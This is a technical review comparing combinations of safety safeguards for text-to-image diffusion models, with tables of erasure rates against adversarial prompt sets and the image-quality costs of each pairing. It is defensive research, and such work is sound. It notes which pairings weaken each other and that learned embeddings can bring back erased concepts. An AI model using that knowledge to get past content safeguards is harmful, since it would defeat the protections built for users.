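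Despite its name, *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) edits the model's weights rather than moderating its outputs. It has the original model generate images of the banned content, fine-tunes a copy on those images to make it more likely to produce them, and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. An administrator can specify the context as well as the content, for instance a named actor advertising a named restaurant chain. In the experiment with the sanitizer, Moderator was used to remove only explicit content, because removing several concepts at once degraded the model.

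### Erasure rates for the pairs

All three adversarial sets target sexual content, so the experiment did not test how the pairs handle violence or hate, although the sanitizer's training covered both. NudeNet, the detector, counts exposed body parts. In images from the unprotected model, it found 581 on SneakyPrompt, 3,596 on Ring-A-Bell and 1,738 on MMA-Diffusion. These counts can fall without a fall in the number of harmful images. The Ring-A-Bell set comes from 931 I2P prompts, so it averages almost four detections per prompt. If a safeguard covers two of four exposed body parts, its erasure rate is 50% even if the image is still explicit.

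In each partner's row below, the first figure is for the partner alone and the second is for the partner with the sanitizer. The three adversarial columns give erasure rates in percent. CLIP score and FID are computed from COCO captions and photographs.

| Safeguard | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.31 | 25.15 |
| Sanitizer alone | 90.9 | 99.1 | 85.2 | 31.00 | 24.56 |
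| Negative prompt | 56.1 → 93.1 | 10.2 → 98.5 | 25.4 → 93.2 | 30.24 → 29.84 | 30.63 → 30.86 |
| SLD | 49.1 → 90.9 | 3.9 → 98.5 | 9.8 → 90.8 | 30.60 → 30.27 | 29.67 → 29.27 |
| ESD | 70.6 → 95.0 | 31.9 → 99.4 | 76.0 → 98.6 | 29.25 → 28.85 | 24.38 → 25.88 |
| POSI | 27.4 → 92.3 | 25.1 → 98.7 | 66.1 → 89.8 | 30.08 → 30.08 | 25.71 → 25.33 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.4 → 85.2 | 42.9 → 98.4 | 79.9 → 90.3 | 30.84 → 30.58 | 26.49 → 25.63 |
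| SafeGen | 44.2 → 86.4 | 81.2 → 98.6 | 94.5 → 93.8 | 31.26 → 30.97 | 25.58 → 25.34 |
| Rickrolling | −5.5 → 89.2 | 1.8 → 98.8 | −2.2 → 81.9 | 31.21 → 30.97 | 25.54 → 24.91 |
| Moderator | 55.9 → 92.6 | 40.5 → 99.1 | 26.3 → 89.3 | 31.57 → 31.33 | 25.38 → 25.14 |

Every pair is far safer than the unprotected model, but only 11 of the 24 results show a pair beating the better of its two safeguards alone. ESD is the only partner for which this happens on all three sets.

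Erasure rates already use the unprotected model as the baseline, so if the two safeguards act independently, the share of detections left by the pair is the product of the shares left by each alone. On MMA-Diffusion, the sanitizer alone leaves 14.8% of the detections and ESD alone leaves 24.0%, so the pair would be expected to leave 3.6%, an erasure rate of 96.4%. The pair actually leaves 1.4%, for an interaction ratio of 0.40. The next table gives the expected erasure rate for every pair, with the interaction ratio in brackets.

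| Partner | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 96.0 (1.7) | 99.2 (1.9) | 88.9 (0.62) |
| SLD | 95.4 (2.0) | 99.2 (1.8) | 86.6 (0.69) |
| ESD | 97.3 (1.9) | 99.4 (0.96) | 96.4 (0.40) |
| POSI | 93.4 (1.2) | 99.4 (2.0) | 95.0 (2.0) |
| Safe-CLIP | 94.4 (2.6) | 99.5 (3.3) | 97.0 (3.3) |
| SafeGen | 94.9 (2.7) | 99.8 (8.5) | 99.2 (7.6) |
| Rickrolling | 90.4 (1.1) | 99.2 (1.4) | 84.8 (1.2) |
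| Moderator | 96.0 (1.8) | 99.5 (1.8) | 89.1 (0.98) |

Only five of the 24 ratios are below 1, and four of those are on MMA-Diffusion. Every pair does worse on SneakyPrompt than independence predicts.

Ring-A-Bell leaves little room for improvement, because the sanitizer alone leaves only 31 of the 3,596 detections. Adding ESD lowers the count to 20, but each of the other seven partners raises it to between 33 and 58, so seven of the eight pairs score slightly below the sanitizer alone. All seven comparisons use the same baseline, and Qiu and colleagues generated images from one fixed random seed per prompt, so a single lucky run of the sanitizer alone could account for all seven losses. Some of the 31 detections may also be false alarms, since *SafeGen* reports that NudeNet found 20 exposed body parts in 1,500 pictures made from harmless prompts. The ratio of 8.5 for SafeGen compares 49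 detections with an expected 6, so it deserves little weight.

On MMA-Diffusion, 258 detections remain after the sanitizer, which leaves more for a second safeguard to remove. The negative prompt removes 25% of detections when used alone on this set, but 54% of those left by the sanitizer. On SneakyPrompt, it removes 56% alone but only 25% of those left by the sanitizer. The two modules therefore reinforce each other on MMA-Diffusion but overlap on SneakyPrompt.

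The sanitizer may improve results on MMA-Diffusion by weakening the request enough for the negative prompt to overcome the rest. On SneakyPrompt, the few detections that remain after the sanitizer is applied may come from prompts that are hard for both safeguards. The experiment did not test either explanation.

### Is the integration seamless?

Qiu and colleagues describe the sanitizer as "orthogonal to existing methods" and say it integrates seamlessly with them. All eight pairs ran, so the claim is true of the software. For safety, it holds best for ESD. Adding the negative prompt, POSI or Moderator also gives better results than the sanitizer alone on two of the three sets.

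The claim fails for Safe-CLIP and SafeGen on SneakyPrompt. The sanitizer alone leaves 53 detections, but adding Safe-CLIP raises the number to 86 and adding SafeGen raises it to 79. If every detection were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in about 1 in 200 comparisons for Safe-CLIP and 1 in 40 for SafeGen. The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest, because one image can produce several detections and making 24 comparisons raises the chance of an odd result. Still, the losses are larger than the differences between Stable Diffusion versions, across which the sanitizer's erasure rate on SneakyPrompt never fell below 88%.

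On SneakyPrompt, adding the sanitizer to SafeGen raises erasure from 44% to 86%, but the sanitizer alone does better than the two together. On MMA-Diffusion, the pair does better than the sanitizer alone but slightly worse than SafeGen alone.

Before the experiment, Qiu and colleagues rated each existing method for "combinability". They gave at least partial credit to POSI, Safe-CLIP, SafeGen and Rickrolling, and none to the negative prompt, SLD, ESD and Moderator. On MMA-Diffusion, the set with the most room for improvement, the four methods without credit all have interaction ratios below 1, and the other four all have ratios above 1. The ratings concerned combination with safeguards in general, so this isn't a strict test, but it suggests that a method's design is a poor guide to how it will combine.

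The trouble with Safe-CLIP may come from its changes to the text encoder. The sanitizer learned to find harmful components in the original CLIP's embeddings, but Safe-CLIP moves the embeddings of harmful text. The sanitizer might therefore miss a token that Safe-CLIP has moved only part of the way to safety. Rickrolling also changes the text encoder, and it lowers the sanitizer's erasure rate on all three sets.

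*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for this idea. It found that forcing unsafe concepts towards single, predefined safe targets disrupts the structure of the embedding space. Redirecting each concept to its closest safe alternative instead recovered up to 8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary recognition tasks. A direct test would be to retrain the sanitizer on Safe-CLIP's encoder and see whether the loss disappears. Even if it did, SafeGen's result would need another explanation, because SafeGen does not change the text encoder.

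### Two predicted conflicts

Qiu and colleagues also predicted that Safe-CLIP can weaken the negative prompt and SLD, and that SafeGen may conflict with ESD. They tested neither prediction, because every combination in their experiment included the sanitizer. The developers of Safe-CLIP and SafeGen had already published results relevant to both predictions.

The argument about Safe-CLIP is that if it encodes the word "nudity" for negative guidance, it produces an embedding of something harmless, and the sampler steers away from that instead of nudity.

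Poppi and colleagues combined Safe-CLIP with a negative prompt and with three SLD presets. They generated five images for each I2P prompt and scored them with NudeNet and Q16 together. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images.

| Guidance | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Expected if independent | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 22.2 | | |
| Negative prompt | 24.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
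| SLD, weak | 25.6 | 19.8 | 15.9 | 1.2 |
| SLD, medium | 17.7 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| SLD, strong | 13.5 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 1.5 |

On average, all four pairs perform better than the better of their two safeguards alone, so Safe-CLIP doesn't disable guidance. But all four perform worse than they would if the two safeguards worked independently, and with the medium and strong presets Safe-CLIP adds almost nothing. This could be partly because both safeguards miss the same harmful content, since Safe-CLIP's data covered the same twenty harmful concepts that SLD uses by default.

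They cannot explain the results for sexual prompts, however. With SLD's medium preset, the share of unsafe images rose from 8.9% to 11.9% when Safe-CLIP replaced the original encoder, even though Safe-CLIP alone cut it from 24.8% to 15.9%. One module must be interfering with the other, and weakened SLD guidance is a plausible cause.

POSI provides a useful comparison, because it rewrites the user's prompt but leaves the encoding of the unsafe description alone. On 300 I2P prompts, Wu and colleagues measured 49% unsafe images from the unprotected model, 24% with POSI, 27% with a negative prompt and 13% with both. The independence expectation is also 13%. With SLD's medium preset the pair reached 13%, where independence predicts 14%. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports similar figures for POSI: 25% alone, 12% with a negative prompt and 16% with SLD's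 medium preset. (POSI added nothing overall to a model with ESD.)

So a text-side safeguard that leaves the unsafe description intact combines with moderate negative guidance about as well as expected if their effects were independent, while one that alters the description does worse. This fits the explanation from Qiu and colleagues but doesn't prove it, since the two experiments used different prompts and safeguards. Encoding the user's prompt with Safe-CLIP and the unsafe description with the original CLIP would be a decisive test. It would also make sense to pass only the user's prompt through the Embedding Sanitizer when combining it with a negative prompt.

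The other predicted conflict is between SafeGen and ESD. Both retrain the denoiser, and training it towards one goal may undo progress towards the other. *SafeGen* argues instead that the two "align well", because SafeGen changes how the denoiser treats visual patterns and ESD changes how it responds to text. In the paper's test of this claim, on 200 adversarial prompts with three images each, SafeGen alone removed 92.8% of the detections and the pair removed 96.0%. ESD alone removed 84.2% in the paper's main test. If the two worked independently, the pair would remove about 98.9%, so it leaves roughly three and a half times as many detections as expected.

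These figures show no outright conflict, but the comparison is shaky. The main results in *SafeGen* put SafeGen alone at 98.2% on the same collection, and the pair would do worse than that. The ESD version also matters. *SafeGen* describes ESD as changing the cross-attention layers, which do not overlap with the self-attention layers that SafeGen edits, but ESD-u changes the self-attention layers too. A conflict is more likely with ESD-u, and this test does not rule it out.

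### The cost to ordinary images

The losses in CLIP score roughly add up. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the sanitizer alone lowers the score by 0.31 and ESD alone lowers it by 2.06. Adding these losses predicts a score of 28.94 for the combination, and the observed score is 28.85. The same method is accurate to within 0.1 for every partner except POSI, whose score doesn't change when the sanitizer is added. An operator can therefore estimate the loss in CLIP score from the results for each safeguard alone, which is not possible for the gain in safety.

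Much of the loss in image quality comes from the partner safeguard rather than the combination. Adding the negative prompt worsens the sanitizer's FID from 24.56 to 30.86, but the negative prompt alone has an FID of 30.63. ESD and the sanitizer each have a slightly better FID than the unprotected model, at 24.38 and 24.56, but together they have a slightly worse one, at 25.88. The sanitizer adds almost no time, POSI adds about 10%, and SLD is the slowest method at about 4.5 seconds per image.

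A stricter sanitizer achieved some of the safety gains without a second safeguard. When Qiu and colleagues trained it with a benign loss of 0.001 instead of 0.01, its erasure rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 85% to 90%. That is close to the results of combining the sanitizer with SLD, POSI or Safe-CLIP, and its CLIP score (30.67) and FID (25.05) were better than those of the combinations. On SneakyPrompt, however, its erasure rate fell to 86%. The versions trained with benign losses of 0 and 0.01 both scored above 90% on that set, so the drop may be due to chance in one training run.

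The default sanitizer paired with ESD compares more favorably with a stricter sanitizer, outperforming even the strictest version on all five measures. That version, trained with no benign loss, erased 93.5% on SneakyPrompt, 98.8% on Ring-A-Bell and 96.1% on MMA-Diffusion, with a CLIP score of 27.07 and an FID of 29.10.

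## Adding text-based safeguards to a model with erased concepts

Qiu and colleagues combined the Embedding Sanitizer with eight other safeguards, and only the pairing with ESD did better than either of its members alone on all three adversarial sets. This suggests that erasing a concept from the denoiser and cleaning the text before it reaches the denoiser can work well together. Later results are mixed. Adding HiRM, a retrained text encoder, made three erased models safer on nearly every test. But SLD and SAFREE, which both start from a written list of unwanted content, often added little to a model treated with the unlearning method DUO, and made it less safe on some tests.

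### Misdirecting the text encoder

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduced HiRM, which retrains part of the CLIP text encoder so that a harmful prompt no longer produces a meaningful embedding. The encoder has 12 blocks, each of which revises the token vectors and passes them to the next. Earlier studies had traced visual attributes such as an artist's style to the first block and found that the full meaning of a phrase forms only in the last few.

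The first block is a good place to intervene, but erasing a concept there is difficult because the block's output consists of basic features that many concepts share. When Lee and colleagues trained the first block to move its output for harmful prompts towards random vectors, the share of images with nudity on 931 I2P prompts fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions also dropped from 31.0 to 18.7.

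HiRM therefore changes the weights of the first block but measures the result at the last one. Its loss is

$$L(\theta_1) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert h_t^{(L)} - c\,\hat{r}_t \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the weights of the first block, the only weights that training changes. $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector for token $t$ of a harmful prompt, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The target direction $\hat{r}_t$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ sets the target vector's length. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to 500. With this loss, 2.5% of the 931 prompts still produced nudity, and the CLIP score was 30.1.

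Training uses a single prompt that lists nine nudity-related terms, and no images. A variant called HiRM-S replaces the random target with a meaningful one. For nudity, the target is the embedding of a nude description minus the typical difference between the embeddings of descriptions with and without nudity.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, HiRM alone leaves little for a second safeguard to block. Its random version cut attack success from 95.8% to zero on one version of the Ring-A-Bell set, and from 67.9% to 8.0% on MMA-Diffusion. Combinations are more informative on a generator where HiRM alone does less well.

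### HiRM on three erased versions of Flux

Flux1.dev, a newer open generator, encodes each prompt with both CLIP and a second text encoder, T5. Lee and colleagues replaced its CLIP encoder with the one they had already retrained and changed nothing else. A harmful request can still reach the denoiser through T5, which is probably why HiRM let through 37.9% on the version of Ring-A-Bell where it had previously let through none.

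They then added HiRM to three versions of Flux with nudity erased from the denoiser. One used ESD. Another used CA, which retrains the denoiser to treat a concept as something more general. The third used EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux. In the table, each partner's row gives the attack success rate in percent without and with HiRM, followed by the interaction ratio in brackets. The numbers 16, 38 and 77 label three versions of the Ring-A-Bell set, each with 95 prompts.

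| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell 16 | Ring-A-Bell 38 | Ring-A-Bell 77 | MMA-Diffusion | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 25.4 | 4.5 |
| HiRM alone | 37.9 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| ESD | 41.1 → 12.6 (0.72) | 33.7 → 7.4 (0.49) | 32.6 → 4.2 (0.25) | 7.1 → 3.3 (1.2) | 2.9 → 2.5 (1.2) |
| CA | 11.6 → 3.2 (0.64) | 11.6 → 2.1 (0.41) | 6.3 → 2.1 (0.66) | 3.2 → 4.4 (3.6) | 1.8 → 1.1 (0.84) |
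| EraseAnything | 29.5 → 3.2 (0.25) | 24.2 → 1.1 (0.10) | 26.3 → 3.2 (0.24) | 6.6 → 2.5 (0.99) | 2.6 → 1.6 (0.83) |

In 14 of the 15 cases the pair does better than either of its members alone, and in 12 it also does better than expected if the two worked independently. For ESD on the first Ring-A-Bell set, the expected failure rate under independence is 17.6%, and the pair's actual rate was 12.6%, a ratio of 0.72. With 95 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is roughly 0.4 to 1.4, so this result alone could be chance. The ratios for EraseAnything are too low to be explained by chance. All nine Ring-A-Bell ratios are below 1, but they aren't separate evidence, because all three partners share the same figures for plain Flux and for HiRM alone.

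The two text encoders offer a possible explanation. With HiRM in place, the request arrives scrambled from CLIP and intact from T5. The intact half may be enough for an unprotected denoiser but too weak for one that ESD or EraseAnything has already made reluctant to draw nudity. (How much of the credit belongs to HiRM and how much to ESD is a separate matter.)

CA is the exception, as adding HiRM raised its failures on MMA-Diffusion from 32 to 44 in 1,000 prompts. The rise may be chance, since retraining HiRM with five different random seeds gave failure rates between 2.0% and 3.3% on the 931 I2P prompts. But if the two safeguards failed independently, there would be only about 12 failures, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 12 and 44. CA learned to redirect requests that the denoiser recognises as nudity, so it might miss a scrambled embedding. Lee and colleagues do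 not investigate this case.

Adding HiRM barely reduced image quality on Flux. The CLIP score on 1,000 ordinary captions fell from 30.7 to 30.6 with ESD and did not change with CA or EraseAnything.

Combining safeguards did more damage in a different experiment, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-S, aimed at nudity, with SPEED, a method that edits the denoiser, here to erase 50 celebrities. Both protections still worked. Attack success on the Ring-A-Bell sets stayed at about 2% or below, and a classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 3.6% of images, against 3.5% with SPEED alone. But the classifier's accuracy on celebrities the model was supposed to keep fell from 88.5% to 79.3%. Lee and colleagues call this a marginal compromise, which seems to understate a loss of nine points. They give no figure for HiRM-S alone on celebrities, so it is unclear whether the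 retrained encoder causes the whole loss or the two edits interfere with each other.

### SAFREE on another erased model

Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *EraseFlow* that SAFREE can also help an erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their erasure method, EraseFlow, trains the denoiser to treat one prompt as another. For the prompt "nudity", the denoiser learns to follow the denoising path that the original model would take for "fully dressed".

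On UnlearnDiffAtk, EraseFlow alone failed on 33.9% of the prompts, SAFREE alone on 85.6%, and the two together on 24.6%. The unprotected model failed on every prompt, so if the two safeguards acted independently, the combination would fail on 29.0%, which gives an interaction ratio of 0.85. This ratio is approximate because the prompts in this collection normally differ from model to model, and with about 140 prompts, the nine-point drop from EraseFlow alone could be chance. On the other three prompt sets, EraseFlow alone failed on less than 3% of prompts, and adding SAFREE changed the result by at most one image.

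Kusumba and colleagues also combined EraseFlow with AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn alone failed on 16.9% of UnlearnDiffAtk attacks. The pair failed on 1.4%, compared with the 5.7% expected if the two safeguards failed independently. The combination required a little extra fine-tuning on harmless prompts, so the modules weren't simply plugged together. Still, as in HiRM's results, a retrained text encoder and an erased denoiser together did better than expected under independence.

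### Unlearning from pictures with DUO

The erased model in the experiment by Shin and colleagues was made with DUO, which Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. They designed it as an alternative to methods such as ESD, which train the denoiser to respond differently to particular words. They argue that language has too many synonyms and indirect expressions for that approach, and that a model that no longer recognizes the word "nudity" may still be able to generate images of it. DUO trains the model to avoid certain images, whatever the prompt.

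Training a model only to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest could also make it forget women and forests, so DUO uses pairs of pictures. To make each pair, it adds some noise to an unsafe picture, then removes the noise while steering away from "naked" and towards "dressed". This produces a safe picture of roughly the same scene, so the main difference within each pair is the content to erase.

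DUO trains on these pairs by preference optimization, a technique that developers also use to fit language models to human preferences. The basic loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_\phi(x^+)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_\phi(x^-)}\right)$$

where $x^+$ is the safe picture, $x^-$ the unsafe one, $p_\phi$ the original model's probability for a picture, $p_\theta$ the probability under the model in training, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the safe picture becomes more likely and the unsafe one less likely, relative to the original model. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a diffusion model, so DUO estimates them from how well the denoiser predicts the noise in each picture. A further term keeps the denoiser's output unchanged when its input is pure noise.

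In DUO, the setting $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. A low $\beta$ allows more change and so stronger unlearning. DUO leaves the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, unchanged. For violence, Park and colleagues trained separate changes to the model for blood, suffering, guns and horror, then merged them. They describe DUO as orthogonal to filters and to guidance during generation, and suggest combining it with other safeguards.

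### What happened when SLD and SAFREE were added

To test this suggestion, Shin and colleagues unlearned nudity and violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four values of $\beta$, then added either SLD's medium preset or SAFREE. They measured nudity with NudeNet on 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, and violence with Q16 on 150 I2P prompts that had very often led to inappropriate images. SLD and SAFREE used the same list of unwanted content, with 17 phrases for nudity and four for violence.

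Each cell below gives the defense success rate in percent, followed by the similarity between the protected model's images and those of plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. Similarity is 1 minus LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, so 1 means no visible change.

| Harm | β | DUO alone | DUO + SLD | DUO + SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 (strongest) | 89.7 / 0.54 | 94.7 / 0.54 | 93.7 / 0.55 |
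| Nudity | 500 | 92.6 / 0.70 | 93.7 / 0.68 | 84.2 / 0.65 |
| Nudity | 1000 | 71.6 / 0.77 | 71.6 / 0.74 | 68.4 / 0.67 |
| Nudity | 2000 (weakest) | 44.2 / 0.80 | 48.4 / 0.78 | 56.8 / 0.68 |
| Violence | 250 (strongest) | 60.7 / 0.32 | 56.0 / 0.31 | 54.0 / 0.31 |
| Violence | 500 | 75.3 / 0.63 | 77.3 / 0.64 | 78.7 / 0.60 |
| Violence | 1000 | 61.3 / 0.82 | 76.0 / 0.78 | 79.3 / 0.73 |
| Violence | 2000 (weakest) | 18.7 / 0.92 | 58.0 / 0.83 | 57.3 / 0.75 |

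The worst result for nudity is SAFREE at $\beta=500$, where defense success fell from 92.6% to 84.2%. Defense failures rose from 7 prompts to 15, which could be due to chance. SLD never lowered defense success for nudity, but at three of the four strengths it prevented at most four more failures.

For violence, each add-on raised the most weakly unlearned model's defense success from 19% to about 57%, a gain far beyond chance. Shin and colleagues still describe the improvements as marginal because they compare methods at equal similarity. The weakest model with SLD reached 58.0% at a similarity of 0.83, while DUO alone at the next strength reached 61.3% at 0.82. An operator could therefore have had slightly more safety for nearly the same change to the images by strengthening DUO instead of adding SLD.

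By the same standard, one of the violence results is a real gain. At $\beta=1000$, DUO with SLD reached 76.0% at a similarity of 0.78. DUO alone needed $\beta=500$ to reach 75.3%, and its similarity was 0.63. So the add-ons did help in the middle of the range, and the word "ineffective" in the paper's title is too strong for violence.

### Why the unwanted words may stop working

Shin and colleagues' proposed explanation is that an unlearned model no longer responds to the words on the list. For SLD, this follows from the formula, in which the correction is a multiple of the difference between the denoiser's predictions for the unsafe description and for an empty prompt. If erasure has made the two predictions nearly equal, SLD has almost nothing to subtract.

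For ESD the arithmetic suggests something worse. If ESD's training reached its target exactly and left the predictions for an empty prompt unchanged, the edited model would satisfy

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) = -\eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\,]$$

for the erased phrase $c$, where $\theta^*$ is the original denoiser. The direction that used to lead towards nudity now leads away from it. SLD subtracts whatever direction it receives, and subtracting this one would push the image back towards nudity. Real training is less exact, and SLD's default description contains many phrases besides the erased one, so the effect may be small. With EraseFlow, SLD would steer away from "fully dressed", which is hardly better. Shin and colleagues tested neither case.

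DUO is a less obvious example of the problem because its training doesn't target words. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes erasure by avoidance from erasure by removal. In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the words no longer lead it there. In removal, the words still guide the model as before, but the concept has become so unlikely that the model draws something nearby instead. Lu and colleagues place ESD nearer to avoidance, and found that methods nearer to removal do more damage to unrelated concepts.

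They did not examine DUO, but it is designed to remove concepts. Negative guidance could fail whether a model avoids a concept or has had it removed. If the model only avoids the concept, the unwanted words no longer point to anything specific for the sampler to steer away from. If the concept has been removed, the words point to a substitute, such as a swimsuit, and the sampler steers away from that instead.

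The violence results offer some indirect support. SLD removed 48% of failures on the model that DUO had unlearned most weakly, then 38% and 8% as the unlearning got stronger, and it increased failures by 12% on the most strongly unlearned model. If SLD worked independently of DUO, it would remove about the same fraction at every strength. SAFREE followed a similar pattern, removing 48%, 47% and 14% of failures before increasing them by 17%.

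Guidance therefore became less useful as unlearning became stronger, as the explanation predicts. But the prompts that still succeed after strong unlearning are the hardest ones, and guidance might have missed them anyway. The results at $\beta=250$ are also doubtful because DUO alone did worse there than at $\beta=500$ and the images barely resembled the originals, so Q16's scores may reflect image damage.

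The explanation may not be needed for nudity. Shin and colleagues give no results for SLD or SAFREE alone on the original model, so we can't tell from their data whether DUO weakened either one. When Qiu and colleagues applied SLD's medium preset to a model with nothing erased, it removed only 3.9% of detections on Ring-A-Bell. A safeguard that does so little alone would probably add little to DUO.

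SAFREE is different because it works reasonably well alone. On the three versions of Ring-A-Bell, Lee and colleagues found that it left 29% to 49% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's failures. When added to the most weakly unlearned DUO model, it left 77% of the failures, and at $\beta=1000$ the number of failures rose slightly. The detector settings and possibly the prompts differed between the two studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that SAFREE is less effective when added to DUO.

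Yet of the safeguards, the proposed cause fits SAFREE worst. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that SAFREE adjusts the text embedding independently of the diffusion model. SAFREE makes its comparison in CLIP's embedding space, and DUO does not change CLIP, so SAFREE flags and projects the same tokens before and after unlearning.

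Shared blind spots could explain why the pair is only roughly as good as its better member at $\beta=2000$, but not why it does worse than DUO alone at $\beta=500$ and $\beta=1000$. Those losses are small enough to be due to chance, but they might also occur because the projected embedding gives DUO's denoiser inputs on which its unlearning is weaker.

### A negative embedding learned from pictures

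Words may no longer describe the unwanted content to an unlearned model, so Shin and colleagues replaced the list with a single embedding learned from example images. They kept the model fixed and adjusted the embedding until the denoiser, given it as a prompt, predicted the noise in a set of harmful pictures as well as possible. Researchers had already used this technique to show that unlearned models can still produce erased content. Here, the safeguards use the embedding to steer away from that content. SLD uses it in place of the unsafe description, and SAFREE uses it to define the unsafe subspace.

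The table compares the written list with the learned embedding, again as defense success in percent and similarity.

| Harm | β | SLD: list → learned | SAFREE: list → learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 94.7 / 0.54 → 100 / 0.42 | 93.7 / 0.55 → 98.9 / 0.49 |
| Nudity | 500 | 93.7 / 0.68 → 97.9 / 0.56 | 84.2 / 0.65 → 96.8 / 0.56 |
| Nudity | 1000 | 71.6 / 0.74 → 98.9 / 0.63 | 68.4 / 0.67 → 95.8 / 0.59 |
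| Nudity | 2000 | 48.4 / 0.78 → 93.7 / 0.71 | 56.8 / 0.68 → 94.7 / 0.63 |
| Violence | 250 | 56.0 / 0.31 → 62.0 / 0.22 | 54.0 / 0.31 → 74.0 / 0.18 |
| Violence | 500 | 77.3 / 0.64 → 81.3 / 0.42 | 78.7 / 0.60 → 93.3 / 0.41 |
| Violence | 1000 | 76.0 / 0.78 → 88.0 / 0.69 | 79.3 / 0.73 → 94.7 / 0.68 |
| Violence | 2000 | 58.0 / 0.83 → 76.0 / 0.79 | 57.3 / 0.75 → 83.3 / 0.71 |

Defense success rose and similarity fell in all 16 comparisons. With SLD at $\beta=1000$, defense success against nudity rose from 71.6% to 98.9%, leaving one failure in 95 prompts, while similarity dropped from 0.74 to 0.63.

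The fall in similarity matters because strengthening DUO would also raise safety while lowering similarity. For nudity, the most weakly unlearned model with SLD and the learned embedding reached 93.7% at a similarity of 0.71, while DUO alone at $\beta=500$ reached 92.6% at 0.70, a difference of one prompt. The repair adds more at higher levels of safety, which DUO alone never reached. The benefit is clearer for violence, where SAFREE with the learned embedding reached 94.7% at a similarity of 0.68, while the best result for DUO alone was 75.3% at 0.63.

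Some of the gain might also come from ruined images. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that detectors such as NudeNet and Q16 often count an image as safe when it has collapsed into meaningless noise. The lowest similarity scores in the table, around 0.2 for violence, suggest this may have happened here.

Learning the embedding takes about 15 minutes per model and requires a collection of harmful pictures, demands that are modest for a developer but awkward for anyone else. Shin and colleagues used 77 pictures for nudity and 150 for violence, all from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The embedding can be reused, at least within one family of models. A nudity embedding learned at $\beta=500$ gave 90.5% or better at the other three strengths.

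The repair can work only if the unlearned model still has some embedding that leads to the erased content, as it does with many erasure methods. Lu and colleagues searched for such embeddings across ten objects and three art styles. The erased concept came back in 66% of images for the version of ESD that edits cross-attention and in 32% for the version that edits the other layers. For gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of pictures of the concept, the figure was under 1%. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, across six erasure methods, that the denoiser's internal responses to an erased concept had weakened but that outside intervention could often bring back objects and nudity. Most art styles and copyrighted characters were harder to recover.

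A learned negative embedding should therefore help less the deeper the erasure. The violence results with SLD fit this. The learned embedding added 18 percentage points over the written list on the most weakly unlearned model and 6 on the most strongly unlearned one. Park and colleagues had already seen that such embeddings, applied to a strongly unlearned DUO model, produced corrupted pictures instead of nudity, and steering away from corruption is of little use.

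A learned embedding might be a better negative than a list of words for any model, so the success of the repair does not prove the diagnosis. Shin and colleagues found that the embedding they had learned from a model with erased concepts also produced harmful images in plain Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it could have served as a negative there too, but they did not try it. Kil and colleagues argue that one broad description is a poor guide even for a model with no erased concepts, because it combines naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses into a single direction. Their method divides each harm into narrower groups and uses example pictures to locate each one in the image. It outperformed SLD and SAFREE on models without erasure.

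### When text-side and weight-side safeguards help each other

HiRM and the Embedding Sanitizer learn what counts as harmful in their own training, before they are combined with the erased denoiser. At run time they change only the denoiser's input, so erasure cannot remove the knowledge they depend on. SLD, by contrast, has to get its direction from the denoiser at every step. This difference most plausibly means that text-side safeguards with their own definition of harm combine well with erasure, while safeguards that depend on what the denoiser has learned about the unwanted words get weaker as erasure gets stronger.

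SAFREE only partly fits this pattern. It also defines the concept outside the denoiser, in CLIP, and it seems to have helped EraseFlow a little, but it did poorly with DUO on nudity. The strength of the text-side module may matter as much as its design. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, HiRM alone left 0% to 2% of Ring-A-Bell prompts unsafe, compared with 26% to 47% for SAFREE. A strong module can remove much of what an erased denoiser misses, whereas a weak one may only catch prompts that the denoiser would have handled anyway.

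No single experiment separates these possibilities. The HiRM pairings used Flux, whose second text encoder complicates the comparison, while the DUO pairings used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure methods also differ, and all of the evidence against guidance comes from one of them. Adding HiRM to the DUO models would show whether DUO is simply hard to combine with other safeguards, and adding SLD to models with ESD would show whether the effect of guidance really changes sign there.

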